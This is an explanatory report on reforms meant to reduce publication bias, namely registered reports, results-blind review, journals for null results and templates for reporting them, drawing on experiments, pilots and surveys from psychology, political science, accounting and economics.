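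### Few experiments on the reforms themselves

The wider research on scientific reform has similar weaknesses. Dudda, Kormann and colleagues (2025), in *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, searched for every study that had tested a way to make research easier to reproduce or replicate, such as registration, data-sharing rules or reporting checklists. They screened about 36,000 records from searches up to August 2023 and found 105 studies. Only 5 were randomized experiments. Only 15 measured reproducibility or replicability directly, and the rest used proxies such as whether researchers shared their data. Dudda and colleagues call the evidence "remarkably limited". Publication bias within this literature does not seem severe, since 44 of the 105 studies reached null or neutral conclusions.

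Pick and colleagues judge the evidence that registered reports reduce publication bias and questionable practices to be much clearer than the evidence for preregistration. That ranking is reasonable because the gaps for registered reports are larger and are always in the same direction. But it rests on comparisons by Scheel and colleagues, Allen and Mehler, and Soderberg and colleagues, which are all observational and mostly from psychology and neighbouring fields. Pick and colleagues found no studies of registered reports or preregistration in ecology and evolutionary biology.

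In a prominent 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Protzko and colleagues reported that new findings from four laboratories had replicated at a high rate, and they credited practices such as preregistration and large samples. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Among other problems, the team had not preregistered the analyses behind its main claim, although the paper said it had. The retraction shows that researchers who study reform can break its rules, and that reviewers can miss a false claim of preregistration even at a journal that takes the subject seriously. It doesn't show that rigorous practices fail, and the study did not test registered reports.

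Random assignment would address self-selection, and the Center for Open Science has set up trials that use it. Its *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports* describes one for researchers who want early access to the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of about 240,000 people in 22 countries. Participants agree to be randomly assigned either to preregister their analysis or to submit it to a journal as a registered report. Since both groups write a plan, the trial comes close to isolating the effect of journal review and the promise of publication. However, it has no group without a plan, and participants may abandon their assigned route. They may also open the data before a journal has accepted their proposal, which would weaken the intervention being tested.

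The second project makes the promise later, when reviewers of an ordinary paper ask for new data or analyses. Authors are usually under pressure to give the answer the reviewers want. Under "registered revisions", they first submit a plan for the extra work, and if the editor approves it, the journal accepts the paper in principle before they do the work. Journals randomly assign eligible papers to this procedure or to ordinary review, and the researchers compare how long decisions take and how often null results appear. The Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* reports that a pilot at seven journals had randomized 24 manuscripts by the end of May 2025, and that 5 of them had reached a final decision.

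## What happened when reviewers judged papers without seeing the results?

Registered reports exclude studies that are already finished, but results-blind review extends part of the idea to them. Authors submit a paper without its results and discussion, reviewers judge the question and methods, and the editor makes a provisional decision before seeing the findings. Experiments have shown that knowing the results changes how reviewers judge the methods, so hiding the results should make their judgments fairer. Journals that tried results-blind review found it workable, but their pilots were too small to show whether it reduces publication bias.

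### The same paper with different results

To test whether results influence reviewers, Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 reviewers for a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology versions of a paper that differed only in their results. The paper described an invented experiment on whether children lose interest in an activity once adults stop rewarding them for it. Behaviourists, who used rewards widely in teaching and therapy, mostly denied that this happens.

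Mahoney sent all the reviewers the same introduction and methods, but randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the rest. The results supported the behaviourist view in the positive version, and for the negative version he swapped the labels on the graph so that the same curves contradicted it. Two groups saw mixed results with a discussion favouring one side or the other, and one group saw no results or discussion. He received 67 reviews and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 meant rejection, 2 major revisions, 4 minor revisions and 6 acceptance.

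| Version | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Reviewers who noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Negative results | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Reviewers rated identical methods much higher when they liked the results. Those who saw no results gave ratings about as high as those who saw positive ones, so hiding the results would have raised the negative paper's ratings without lowering the positive paper's.

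The error in the last column was an accident. The methods section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Reviewers of the negative version were far more likely to point this out than reviewers of the positive version. They weren't inventing a flaw, only looking harder for one, which makes this kind of bias difficult for an editor to spot. (The 36% isn't directly comparable, because reviewers who saw the results had a second clue in a table that listed 12 children.)

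Each version went to only 15 reviewers, and "negative" here meant contrary to the reviewers' theory, not null. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* cites the experiment as evidence of how reviewers treat null studies, but Mahoney didn't test that. Reviewers who weren't shown the results still disagreed. Their recommendations had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so they must have ranged from outright rejection to acceptance without changes.

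A larger test in 2008 and 2009 did include a null result. It involved two orthopaedic journals, The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery and Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research. Researchers randomly gave 238 reviewers one of two versions of a fabricated clinical trial, and 210 returned reviews. When the paper reported that one treatment worked better, 97.3% of reviewers recommended publication, compared with 80.0% when it reported no difference. Reviewers again rated identical methods higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53), and they found fewer of the errors planted in it (an average of 0.41 against 0.85).

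Other evidence suggests a weaker bias. Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* describes an experiment that Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz ran at a psychology conference in 2015. They placed versions of a fake 300-word abstract among the real ones and had 127 reviewers score them. The version with a significant result scored about one point higher out of ten, which Elson and colleagues thought too little to affect many acceptances. The reviewers may have been unusually alert to publication bias, since the organisers supported open science.

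*Publication bias in editorial decision making* looked at real manuscripts instead of fake ones. After adjustment for study quality and other characteristics, positive studies had 30% higher odds of publication than negative ones. The margin of error ran from 13% lower to 96% higher, so the result is compatible with no bias or a good deal of it. As with the TESS papers, authors may have held back the null results they expected journals to reject.

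### What hiding the results can't fix

Results-blind review makes p and q, the acceptance rates for positive and null results, equal at one stage of one journal's process, but it doesn't hold an author to a plan she made before seeing the data. She may have tried five analyses and described only the successful one in her methods section, and a reviewer who can't see the results is even less likely to notice. *The perceived feasibility of methods to reduce publication bias* also notes that authors still write the introduction and methods after they know the results.

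If results-blind review is optional, a researcher can send her null results there and her positive ones to ordinary review. Findley and colleagues worried that reviewers would then assume any paper with its results withheld had a null result.

The TESS survey experiments suggest that fairer reviewing might achieve little by itself. Researchers wrote up 17 of the 48 null studies, and 10 were published. If journals had accepted those 17 at the same rate as papers with strong results (64%), about 11 would have been published. If the prospect of a fair review had persuaded researchers to write up all 48, about 31 would have been. Most of the potential gain therefore depends on authors hearing about the policy and trusting it before they abandon a study.

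Results-blind review does have a practical advantage over registered reports, because it can be used for studies finished years ago. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* notes that the wait for a registered report's approval can be hard to fit around student projects. The Journal of Business and Psychology introduced a similar option, in which researchers with completed studies first submit only the introduction, methods and analysis plan.

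### Comparative Political Studies

In 2014 the journal Comparative Political Studies invited papers without results for a special issue. Authors could send a finished study with the results removed or a plan for a study they had yet to run. Findley and colleagues, the guest editors, received 19 submissions, 9 of them plans. One author withdrew, and the editors rejected eight without review and sent the other ten to reviewers. The editors accepted three after revisions. Two of those teams had not yet collected their data, and the third had collected it but not analysed it. So the pilot published no finished studies with known results, and its three papers were closer to registered reports.

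The guest editors asked 43 people to review papers without results, and 16 declined (37%), compared with the journal's usual 47%. The editors had feared that academics would refuse such requests. The reviewers paid close attention to whether the theory made sense and whether the design would test it. They also objected to papers that listed enough hypotheses to cover every possible outcome, a practice that Findley and colleagues call "hypothesis trolling". In an ordinary paper, the author could have deleted the hypotheses that failed. The guest editors and the journal's permanent editors thought the reviews were better than average, though they had no ordinary reviews of the same papers for comparison.

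Reviewers found it much harder to say what a null result would be worth. They repeatedly asked whether one would move the debate forward, and decided it would not for many of the rejected papers and even one of the accepted ones. Some theories seemed too implausible to be worth disproving. In other cases, a simpler theory already explained the facts, or the experiment was so remote from the theory that a null result would discredit only the experiment. So even without seeing the actual result, reviewers could still reject a paper because of one they imagined.

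Authors who understand this will choose questions where either answer is interesting, such as whether giving local governments control over spending increases or reduces corruption. The four guest editors disagreed about whether choosing questions this way would be good for political science. Some welcomed the prospect that tests would steadily accumulate, including a record of theories that failed. Others feared that researchers would avoid large, risky questions.

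One of the three accepted studies produced a null result. In a laboratory experiment in the United Arab Emirates, Sarah Bush and three colleagues tested whether images of an authoritarian ruler increase support for the regime, and found no effect. They told The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, that as junior academics they were relieved that the work would still count. They also said the reviewers had improved the experiment before they ran it, but that acceptance had tied them to the plan even after they thought of useful changes. Retraction Watch's *We’re blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?* reports that a second study had partly null results, but three papers are too few to estimate how often studies accepted this way produce null results.

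The journal's permanent editors, Ansell and Samuels, were less enthusiastic. They published a cautionary note, *Journal Editors and "Results-Free" Research* (2016), in the special issue and set out several objections in The Monkey Cage. They warned that authors could rewrite a design to fit their findings, or preregister several designs and submit the one that worked. Some reviewers also refused to believe that authors didn't know their results. These are serious problems for finished studies but not for experiments that nobody has run.

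Ansell and Samuels also argued that reviewers who can't see the data can't ask for further checks on it, which leaves more of the work to editors. A second round of review with the results visible could restore much of that scrutiny. They had a more fundamental objection to judging papers by their designs, because the value of much influential research depends on whether its results challenge existing findings. They also doubted that null results were a good use of limited journal space. On this view, part of an editor's job is to prefer some results over others.

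The format also suited only some kinds of research. Nearly all the submissions were experiments or close to it, and none was qualitative. Historians and ethnographers often develop hypotheses while examining the evidence, so they can't easily describe a study without it. Ansell and Samuels concluded that "we are not likely to repeat it", and the journal did not plan to offer results-blind review as a regular option. The guest editors had wanted other journals to offer it as one choice among several.

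Editors elsewhere have been cautious too. In the survey behind *The perceived feasibility of methods to reduce publication bias*, researchers rated two-stage review 3.4 on average and editors rated it 2.7. *Results-blind review* (Woznyj, Grenier and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 203 editorial board members in the organisational sciences and found them open to the idea but hesitant to put it into practice.

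### BMC Psychology

In 2016 the publisher BioMed Central announced what it called the first randomized trial of results-blind review. Authors submitting to its journal BMC Psychology could volunteer. The first 10 volunteers would all get results-blind review, to show that the process was practical, and the journal would randomly assign later volunteers to results-blind or ordinary review. As with a registered report, provisional acceptance would stand unless the authors departed from their aims and methods without justification.

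Both groups would have been volunteers, so this design would have avoided self-selection, but it would not have shown how well the process works for authors who don't volunteer.

Button, Clark and colleagues reported on the first phase in *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review*. The phase began that December and, by the time of their report, had a target of 20 papers. Of the first 50 research articles submitted, 14 (28%) joined. Six had received a first decision, after an average of 46 days compared with 82 for the journal's standard submissions. That difference is hard to interpret because eight papers were still waiting, so the average included only the fastest decisions. The phase also had no comparison group, so it could test whether the process ran smoothly but not whether it changed what the journal published.

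BMC Psychology ran a trial of results-blind review until 2020. The journal has put the articles that went through the process in a collection, but neither it nor Button's team appears to have published outcome data, and it is unclear whether random assignment ever began. The best-designed attempt to measure how results-blind review affects publication bias has therefore produced no public results.

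### More planning, less follow-up in accounting

The Journal of Accounting Research used registered reports for its 2017 conference. The journal accepted eight of 71 proposals in principle, after at least two rounds of revision. *No System Is Perfect* (Bloomfield, Rennekamp and Steenhoven, 2018) examined the eight resulting papers and surveyed the authors, reviewers and conference audience. It found that the promise to publish changed both what authors reported and when they did their work.

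The authors put more effort into planning and collecting data than is typical in accounting. They proposed larger samples, collected more complicated data by hand and ran experiments in more difficult settings. Once they had the results, they did less unplanned analysis and less rewriting. It makes sense to do the hard work on the proposal, because another month spent improving a paper gains the author very little after in-principle acceptance, whereas in ordinary review it can turn a rejection into an acceptance.

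The papers reported weaker results than readers would expect. Several could have looked more impressive if the authors had been free to choose which hypotheses, subsamples and analyses to highlight. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that the individual results were more reproducible but that most of the papers could have been more thorough and better focused. They based this conclusion on the papers, the procedure and the surveys. They did not repeat the studies, and they had no matched group of ordinary papers for comparison.

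Whether this is a good trade depends on how researchers use their freedom after seeing the results. So Bloomfield and colleagues also surveyed authors who had recently published in six well-regarded accounting journals, and nearly 300 replied. On the whole, they thought this freedom improved research. They worried most about colleagues choosing which measures and analyses to report, and slightly less about colleagues dropping whole subsamples, such as an industry or a period. They saw substantial benefit and little harm in collecting more data or excluding unusual observations.

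Two stories from *No System Is Perfect* show why follow-up work is hard to judge. One professor recalled running an experiment as a doctoral student in which the expected pattern appeared under one condition but not another. The dissertation committee advised leaving out the condition that "didn't work" because the rest would be easier to explain. This made the paper clearer but misled readers about the evidence. Another professor remembered reviewing a paper with conflicting results. A second reviewer suggested a different theory that fitted them much better, and, as far as the professor could recall, the authors collected additional data that supported it before they published. The theory began as a guess made after the fact, but the additional data gave it something closer to a proper test.

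The argument for shifting effort towards planning is that rewriting a paper can't fix some mistakes, such as a sample that is too small or a missing control group. Most p-hacking also happens in work done after the results are known. Even follow-up that the survey respondents considered harmless can mislead. Suppose a researcher tests for an effect that doesn't exist and, if the result isn't significant at the 5% level, doubles the sample and tests again. The chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 8%. The respondents had also all succeeded under the ordinary system, so they had reason to think well of it.

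The argument against judging papers without their results is that researchers learn from their data, and a plan can't anticipate everything. Authors in the pilot struggled to plan in enough detail, and reviewers struggled to evaluate an analysis without seeing whether it had worked. The missing follow-up might not matter if another team could do it, but accounting is a small field whose journals publish a few long articles, and Bloomfield and colleagues feared that nobody would be able to publish work that only filled the gaps.

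They regarded registration as a useful addition to ordinary review but not an adequate replacement for it. Much of the loss looks repairable. They suggested getting more outside feedback before acceptance, setting looser but clearer limits on later revisions, and publishing short ordinary articles to complete what registered reports leave unfinished. An editor could ask for more exploratory work at Stage 2 without reopening the decision to publish, as long as the paper labels that work as unplanned.

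### The Journal of Development Economics

The Journal of Development Economics started accepting registered reports, which it calls "pre-results review", in March 2018. *Pre-results Review at the Journal of Development Economics* (Foster, Karlan and colleagues) reports that by July 2019 the journal had received 46 proposals, accepted 5 and rejected 25. About 17% of the decided proposals were accepted, compared with 6% to 8% of ordinary submissions. The true rate may have been higher, because accepted proposals took 136 days on average and rejected ones 57, so the 16 undecided proposals probably included a larger share of eventual acceptances.

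Reviewers had the same difficulty as those in political science and accounting. Foster and colleagues call a full set of results tables "a crutch, almost", and see the discomfort of working without it as a reason to continue. Staff at the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences, which helped run the pilot, interviewed 12 authors who had received final decisions. Almost all said the process had improved their projects.

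The editors had hoped that guaranteed publication would encourage riskier research. Their first impression was that the proposals were about as risky as ordinary submissions. If that holds in other fields, riskier hypotheses would explain less of the gap between registered reports and ordinary papers in psychology. But this was only an impression, and it came from outside psychology.

This pilot became a permanent option, unlike the one in political science. Development economists already ran many randomized experiments and wrote detailed analysis plans for them, so registered reports required less change. Fieldwork can also take years, which makes an early promise of publication especially valuable to someone looking for a job or promotion. The journal adapted the format to the field by letting authors make some departures from their plans if they explained them, for example when a government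 changed its policy or people in the study moved away. In July 2019 the journal had no finished papers yet, and Foster and colleagues did not yet know whether its authors would cut back on exploratory work as the accounting researchers had.

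## Why did journals for null results stay small or close?

Registered reports and results-blind review change how existing journals choose papers. A simpler idea is to start new journals for null results, which scientists have done at least a dozen times since the 1990s. Most of these journals closed, and even the most successful published only about 20 papers in a good year. The journals made it easier to get a null result accepted, but gave most researchers little reason to confirm one and write it up.

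### Fifteen years of one journal

The largest attempt, the Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine, opened in 2002 at BioMed Central. Its founding editors wanted rigorous studies that contradicted accepted models, clinical trials in which a new treatment did no better than current ones, and reports of methods that didn't work. They used Karl Popper's argument that one black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white, however many white ones people have seen.

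The *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine* published 2 papers in its first year and 22 in 2015, its most productive year, according to *Reevaluating the Quest for Negative Results* (Teytelman, 2018). By the time it closed in September 2017, it had published 214, or about 13 a year. Its final volume includes a study in which the lung disease silicosis did not worsen arthritis in mice, and two that found no link between a gene variant and glaucoma in Saudi patients.

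The *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine* was publishing close to its peak output when it closed, and the publisher gave success as the reason. According to the closing statement, preserved in ScholarWorks' library record for the journal, many other journals had followed its lead, so "there is no longer a need for a specific journal" for null results.

The publisher could send authors to another of its titles, BMC Research Notes. In February of that year, BioMed Central (2017) had announced that this journal would focus on null results, small experiments and unused data from every scientific field. But its editor said its purpose was to help researchers publish material "which would not be published elsewhere". This is hard to reconcile with the claim, seven months later, that many journals were already publishing null results.

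### The other titles

*Negative results* (Teixeira da Silva, 2015) listed 13 outlets devoted to null results, of which five were still active in June 2015. The discontinued ones included the Journal of Negative Observations in Genetic Oncology (founded in 1997), the Journal of Spurious Correlations (2005) and the Journal of Interesting Negative Results (2008). The list is rough because it includes a database and a section of an ordinary journal, and it counts a title as discontinued if its website was down or it had published nothing for a year. One ecology and evolution journal that it counted as discontinued published two more papers in 2016.

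Teytelman tracked nine titles, which together published 46 papers in 2016 and 33 in 2017. The table leaves out one that published nothing in either year.

| Journal | Started | Papers in 2016 | Papers in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine | 2002 | 21 | 15 (closed in September) |
| Journal of Pharmaceutical Negative Results | 2010 | 11 | 9 |
| All Results Journals (four titles) | 2010 | 7 | 2 |
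| Journal of Articles in Support of the Null Hypothesis | 2002 | 5 | 7 |
| Journal of Negative Results: Ecology and Evolutionary Biology | 2002 | 2 | 0 |

The Journal of Articles in Support of the Null Hypothesis published an average of only four papers a year, yet it outlasted its larger rival. Elsevier's *Why science needs to publish negative results* reports "a great number of positive reactions" to the launch of New Negatives in Plant Science, but the company has since discontinued the journal.

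### A paper that is easy to publish but worth little

Nosek, Spies and Motyl (2012), in *Scientific Utopia*, called such journals "doomed to fail" because a journal for papers that no other journal will take announces its own low status. In terms of the earlier formula, a null-results journal raises q, a null result's chance of acceptance, but lowers V, the value of the publication. Recall the researcher who needs four weeks to write up a null result and values an ordinary paper at ten weeks of work. If a null-results journal is 90% likely to accept her paper, but she values a paper there at only three weeks, her expected return is 2.7 weeks and she still moves on. (A separate benchmark for hallucinations could have the same weakness if developers care mainly about the accuracy rankings.)

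There is some evidence that these outlets had low prestige. None of the 13 had an impact factor in 2015, and Teixeira da Silva notes that many countries reward scientists, sometimes in cash, for publishing in journals that have one. It is harder to show that their papers were rarely cited. Rankless lists about 2,600 citations for 206 papers in the *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine*, or nearly 13 each. A few papers may have received most of those citations, but other scientists were clearly using some of the work.

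A powerful backer might make publishing in such a journal more valuable. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, reports that Jay Bhattacharya, as director of the US National Institutes of Health, proposed an agency-supported journal for replications and null results. Researchers might take the journal more seriously if the agency also counted papers published there when awarding grants.

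### What researchers say about null results

Springer Nature, which owns BioMed Central, surveyed 11,069 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 98% saw value in null results, and 53% had worked on a project that produced mostly or only null results. *Current practices in sharing null results* reports that 68% of researchers with null results had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal. Slightly more had told colleagues directly or presented the results at a conference (32% each). The sharing percentages are based on 7,057 respondents, although 53% of the full sample would be only about 5,900.

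The survey probably overstates enthusiasm for null results. Springer Nature recruited from its own audience, and people who cared about the subject were more likely to finish the questionnaire. The publisher also has a commercial interest in the findings, since the white paper by Emery, O’Donnell and Dhand (2025) lists Springer Nature journals among the places that consider null results.

*Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* reports the concerns of 1,489 respondents who had null results and thought sharing them was important but had never tried to.

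| Concern about publishing null results | Share |
|---|---|
| Journals are unlikely to accept them | 69% |
| Not knowing which journals to try | 52% |
| Few citations | 35% |
| A poor impression on peers | 21% |
| Too much time | 20% |
| Harm to one's career | 13% |

Null-results journals should have solved the first two problems, but only 15% of all respondents knew of any journal that encouraged null results. Obscurity may have hurt these journals as much as low status did. We can't tell from the survey, because most of the journals had closed years before it and it did not ask why researchers had avoided them.

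Having "negative" in the name may also have put some authors off, but that alone can't explain why these journals stayed small. Respondents disliked the term "negative results", and a medical student from Malaysia objected that a properly run experiment produces a new result whatever it finds. But five of the nine journals in Teytelman's count didn't have "negative" in their names, and together they published only 12 papers in 2016.

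Researchers who submitted null results had less trouble than the others feared. Journals accepted 58% of their most recent submissions, though some authors needed many attempts. A medical researcher in Denmark spent two years trying a dozen journals and had to make the paper sound less negative. About 17% of researchers with null results had published some in a journal. Of those who had published, 20% reported a bad consequence and 6% thought it had harmed their careers. But researchers who expected trouble may never have submitted their null results.

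### The cost of being sure

Teytelman saw that scientists rarely posted negative results even when journals were not the obstacle. He co-founded protocols.io, a website where scientists share methods without peer review or limits on space. In 2015 the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation announced $8 million in grants for about 100 laboratories to develop ways of getting DNA into single-celled marine organisms. It also paid protocols.io to host a group where they could share successes and failures. After two years, fewer than 5 of the 150 methods they had posted reported negative results, even though the scientists discussed their failures freely in meetings and online comments.

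When Teytelman's team asked why scientists didn't share failed results, the scientists said that in a year they might try a hundred variations of a technique and find one that worked. They would test that one repeatedly, but the other 99 had each failed only once, perhaps because of a mistake or because the method suited a different species. Checking each failure properly could take so long that they would never find the method that worked. Teytelman, who had wanted people to share such results, concluded that pushing scientists to write up tentative failures would do science a disservice.

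A blog post by the Raj Laboratory (2014) describes a similar imbalance in tests of other people's findings. Suppose one team reports that a gene becomes more active under certain conditions, and a second team checks this with a different technique. If the results agree, the second team is finished. If they don't, critics will blame the new technique, so the second team has to repeat the original experiment with the original materials. If the repeat gives the original result, the team then has to spend months finding out why the two techniques disagree.

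This explanation fits laboratory science better than the TESS survey experiments, where most of the remaining work was writing and researchers most often gave up because the result seemed unpublishable. So the main obstacle is probably the effort of confirming a result for some kinds of research, and the low expected reward for others.

### Did other journals take over?

Evidence from neuroscience suggests that the Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine declared success too early when it closed. *Ending publication bias* (Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues, 2025) cites a US government institute's analysis of 215 neuroscience journals. It found that 180 did not explicitly welcome null studies, and only 14 appeared to accept them without extra conditions, such as stronger evidence than they would require for a positive result. A journal that does not mention null results may still publish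 them, but an author can't count on it.

The closing statement is more convincing if it refers to general journals that judge only whether research is sound. The best known, PLOS ONE, opened in 2006. *A Study of Innovative Features in Scholarly Open Access Journals* quotes the journal's promise to publish every technically sound paper and let readers decide which ones matter. Nosek and colleagues preferred this model because null results can appear beside positive ones without being labeled as papers nobody else wanted.

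Authors used the new journals. *Adoption of the open access business model in scientific journal publishing* (2020) puts the output of 19 such journals at about 58,000 articles in 2017. The specialist null-result journals published 33 that year. If 1% of the articles in the 19 journals mainly reported null results, that would be about 580 papers, more than 17 times the specialist journals' output.

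Nobody seems to have measured what share of the papers in these journals report null results. *Emerging trends in peer review* noted in 2015 that no study had examined whether these journals published more null results, although PLOS ONE alone had published over 131,000 papers. In 2012 Damian Pattinson, then PLOS ONE's editorial director, wrote that submissions of null results and replications "were not hugely forthcoming", even though such papers had been a key reason for starting the journal. Clark (2017), in *Negative Results*, wrote on the journal's behalf that scientists were reporting null results more often but that they "remain rare".

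Some of the null results that PLOS ONE did publish were useful. In 2016 a team reported in Nature Biotechnology that a protein called NgAgo could edit genes. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the result, and two published their failed attempts in PLOS ONE in 2017, the year the original paper was retracted. PLOS's *Positively Negative* introduced a special collection that included three failed attempts to replicate evidence of precognition, the supposed ability to sense the future.

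*Publication bias or research misconduct?* (Barnett, 2022) plotted more than 64,000 z-values from across PLOS ONE, not just from papers about null findings. A z-value is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, and values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. The journal's editors are not supposed to reject papers for lacking significance, but the plot still had large spikes at the significance threshold. Barnett took the spikes as evidence that many researchers reanalyse their data until they reach significance. Researchers who never write up null results would produce a similar pattern without reanalysing anything, so the plot can't distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, editors who treat all results equally can publish only what authors submit.

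### Reports short enough to write

The Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zürich, has tried to reduce the work involved. Its researchers examined 75 preregistered studies of "nudges", which use information to encourage behaviour such as applying for citizenship. By the end of October 2020, 16 had led to published papers, 19 to working papers and 40 to no public paper. None of the published papers and only one of the working papers reported mainly null results. Some of the 40 studies without a public paper were probably unfinished, but the group thought it very likely that the 40 included many more null results.

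The group proposed that researchers post a brief report online whenever they can't or don't want to publish a null result in a journal. Its template covers the design, the main findings and possible explanations, such as low power, poor measurement, problems in carrying out the study or a mistaken theory. Authors don't have to establish which explanation is right, so they avoid much of the work that deterred Teytelman's scientists.

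One of the group's own reports describes an attempt to increase citizenship applications among low-income immigrants in New York. The researchers gave some people clearer information and others the same information plus the chance to book a workshop appointment. Neither increased applications compared with a simpler message. The report suggests that the study was too small to detect a modest effect, that the workshop had only one date and location, or that nudges can't do much about a form that takes five to twelve hours to complete. Another team could use these details to plan a better test, even though the study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

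A convenient format may not be enough to get researchers to report null results. The American Economic Association's registry already let researchers post their results, but of its 3,989 studies in October 2020, only 20 included a preliminary report of results and 394 linked to a paper. The Immigration Policy Lab therefore requires its members to write a report for every preregistered study with a null result. The requirement may also make null results less embarrassing.

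Curry and colleagues suggest that funders pilot one-page summaries of null results and let reviewers see them when the same researchers next apply for money. This would give researchers a reason to spend an afternoon on a report that no journal will publish.

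## Why did most researchers not switch, and what did mandates change?

Most researchers have never written a registered report, although hundreds of journals accept them. By contrast, medical journals and US law required teams to register clinical trials in a public database, and most now do. Teams less often follow rules that are harder to check or that nobody enforces, such as those requiring them to report the outcomes they registered and post their results on time.

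### Many journals, few articles

A journal can offer registered reports by adding a page to its instructions for authors, so the number of participating journals is a poor guide to how many researchers use the format. Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2018) counted both journals and articles in *Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports*, and Chambers (2019) gave newer figures. The last row of the table dates from 2021.

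| Date | Journals offering the format | Completed reports | Journals that had published them |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | 91 | 91 | Not stated |
| 2019 | Over 200 | About 200 | About 30 |
| 2021 | Over 300 | 591 | 94 |

In 2021, more than two thirds of the participating journals had not yet published a registered report. Some had only just adopted the format, and a journal typically takes about a year to publish its first one. But submissions were also scarce. The 29 journals that answered Hardwicke and Ioannidis's survey had received 334 plans, an average of about 12 each.

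Growth in the number of journals offering registered reports may have slowed. *Registered report adoption in academic journals* found 278 that offered the format as a regular option in July 2023. The Center for Open Science counts over 300, but that includes journals that used the format for a single special issue, and the total had already passed 300 in 2021. The format is also concentrated in experimental psychology. Among journals in a large citation index, 34% of those in that field offered it, compared with 7% in psychology and psychiatry as a whole and at most 1% in medicine, economics and the social sciences.

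Even in psychology, few articles are registered reports. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* searched the titles and abstracts of nearly 60,000 articles from 12 journals for phrases such as "registered report" and found 82, or 0.14%. The search missed any article that mentioned its registration only in the main text, and it covered three years before the format existed. But even if it missed nine out of ten registered reports, the share would still be under 2%. Authors use the format more where editors promote it. About one in 15 research submissions to Communications Psychology, which encourages the format for all research that tests hypotheses, had been a registered report, according to *Reciprocating trust in Registered Reports* (2024).

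PLOS One offers researchers two ways to publish a research plan: registered reports, and study protocols, which carry no promise to publish the results. Soper, Cadwallader and Hrynaszkiewicz (2026), in *Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale*, report that the journal had published 62 registered report articles by August 2026, six years after it introduced them. Over five years it had published 2,726 study protocols, 44 times as many. Some of the 62 may be plans whose results have not yet been published, since PLOS One publishes the two stages of a registered report separately.

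Authors get a published plan either way, so credit for planning can't explain the difference. Authors of registered reports also accept a delay and a fixed plan in return for the promise of publication. That promise matters less at PLOS One than elsewhere because the journal aims to publish every sound study anyway.

The promise should be worth much more at a highly selective journal such as Nature. Nature began inviting registered reports in 2023, but only for studies that tested hypotheses in cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences. It published its first completed one in 2026. The press release *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (3 June 2026) announced that the journal was opening the format to every field it covers and to studies that don't test a hypothesis, such as large data collections and comparisons of methods.

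The social psychologist William Brady led that first study, which changed what 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky saw in their feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Research Information's *Nature expands Registered Reports to all research disciplines* quotes Brady calling the format a "no-brainer", because the promise made it safe to put so much time and money into one project. Few studies are that expensive, so Brady had more to gain than most authors. *Expanding registered reports* (2022) describes how a sister journal, Nature Communications, went through the same steps. The journal accepted the format in a few fields from 2020, published its first report in November 2022 and then opened the format to all fields.

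### What holds authors back

The most obvious drawback is delay. *Misaligned incentives in mental health research* puts the usual wait for Stage 1 review at several months, which is a serious problem for someone near the end of a PhD or grant. A researcher on a two-year contract who waits four months loses a sixth of it before collecting any data. An ecologist who misses the field season may have to wait for the next one. *Opportunities and challenges for Registered Reports in ecology and evolution* adds that some journals set a deadline for the finished paper, and that every registered report its authors had worked on needed an extension.

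The same article describes a difficulty for students. They often learn to analyse data by working with data they have already collected, so they can't write a detailed analysis plan at the start. A supervisor could write the plan for them, but the project would then feel less like their own.

Delay is probably not the only reason most researchers did not switch to registered reports. It should deter researchers on short contracts the most, but at Cortex, PhD students and postdoctoral researchers led 78% of the registered reports submitted, compared with 67% of a sample of ordinary articles. These figures leave out everyone who considered the format and gave up, but they suggest that some junior researchers value a guaranteed publication enough to wait for it.

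Unfamiliarity also matters. In *Registered Reports Community Feedback*, Meghreblian (2023) describes urging friends to try the format and repeatedly hearing the same excuses: they had never written one and lacked confidence, someone more senior made the decisions, or they were too busy to do so much work at the beginning. This is anecdotal, but interviews with animal researchers in Switzerland suggest the same about ordinary preregistration, which requires much less. *Qualitative study reveals perceived barriers and facilitators of preregistration in animal research* found that people who had never preregistered mostly listed burdens, while those who had done so mostly listed benefits.

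Researchers inexperienced with preregistration feared extra paperwork, the theft of their ideas and a loss of flexibility. Some of these fears were mistaken, since researchers can amend a preregistration and keep it private for a time. Those with experience may have changed their minds after trying preregistration, or they may have tried it first because they expected to benefit. In *A survey of researchers’ attitudes to preregistration in animal research*, only 13 of the 334 people who answered open questions had ever preregistered a study before collecting data.

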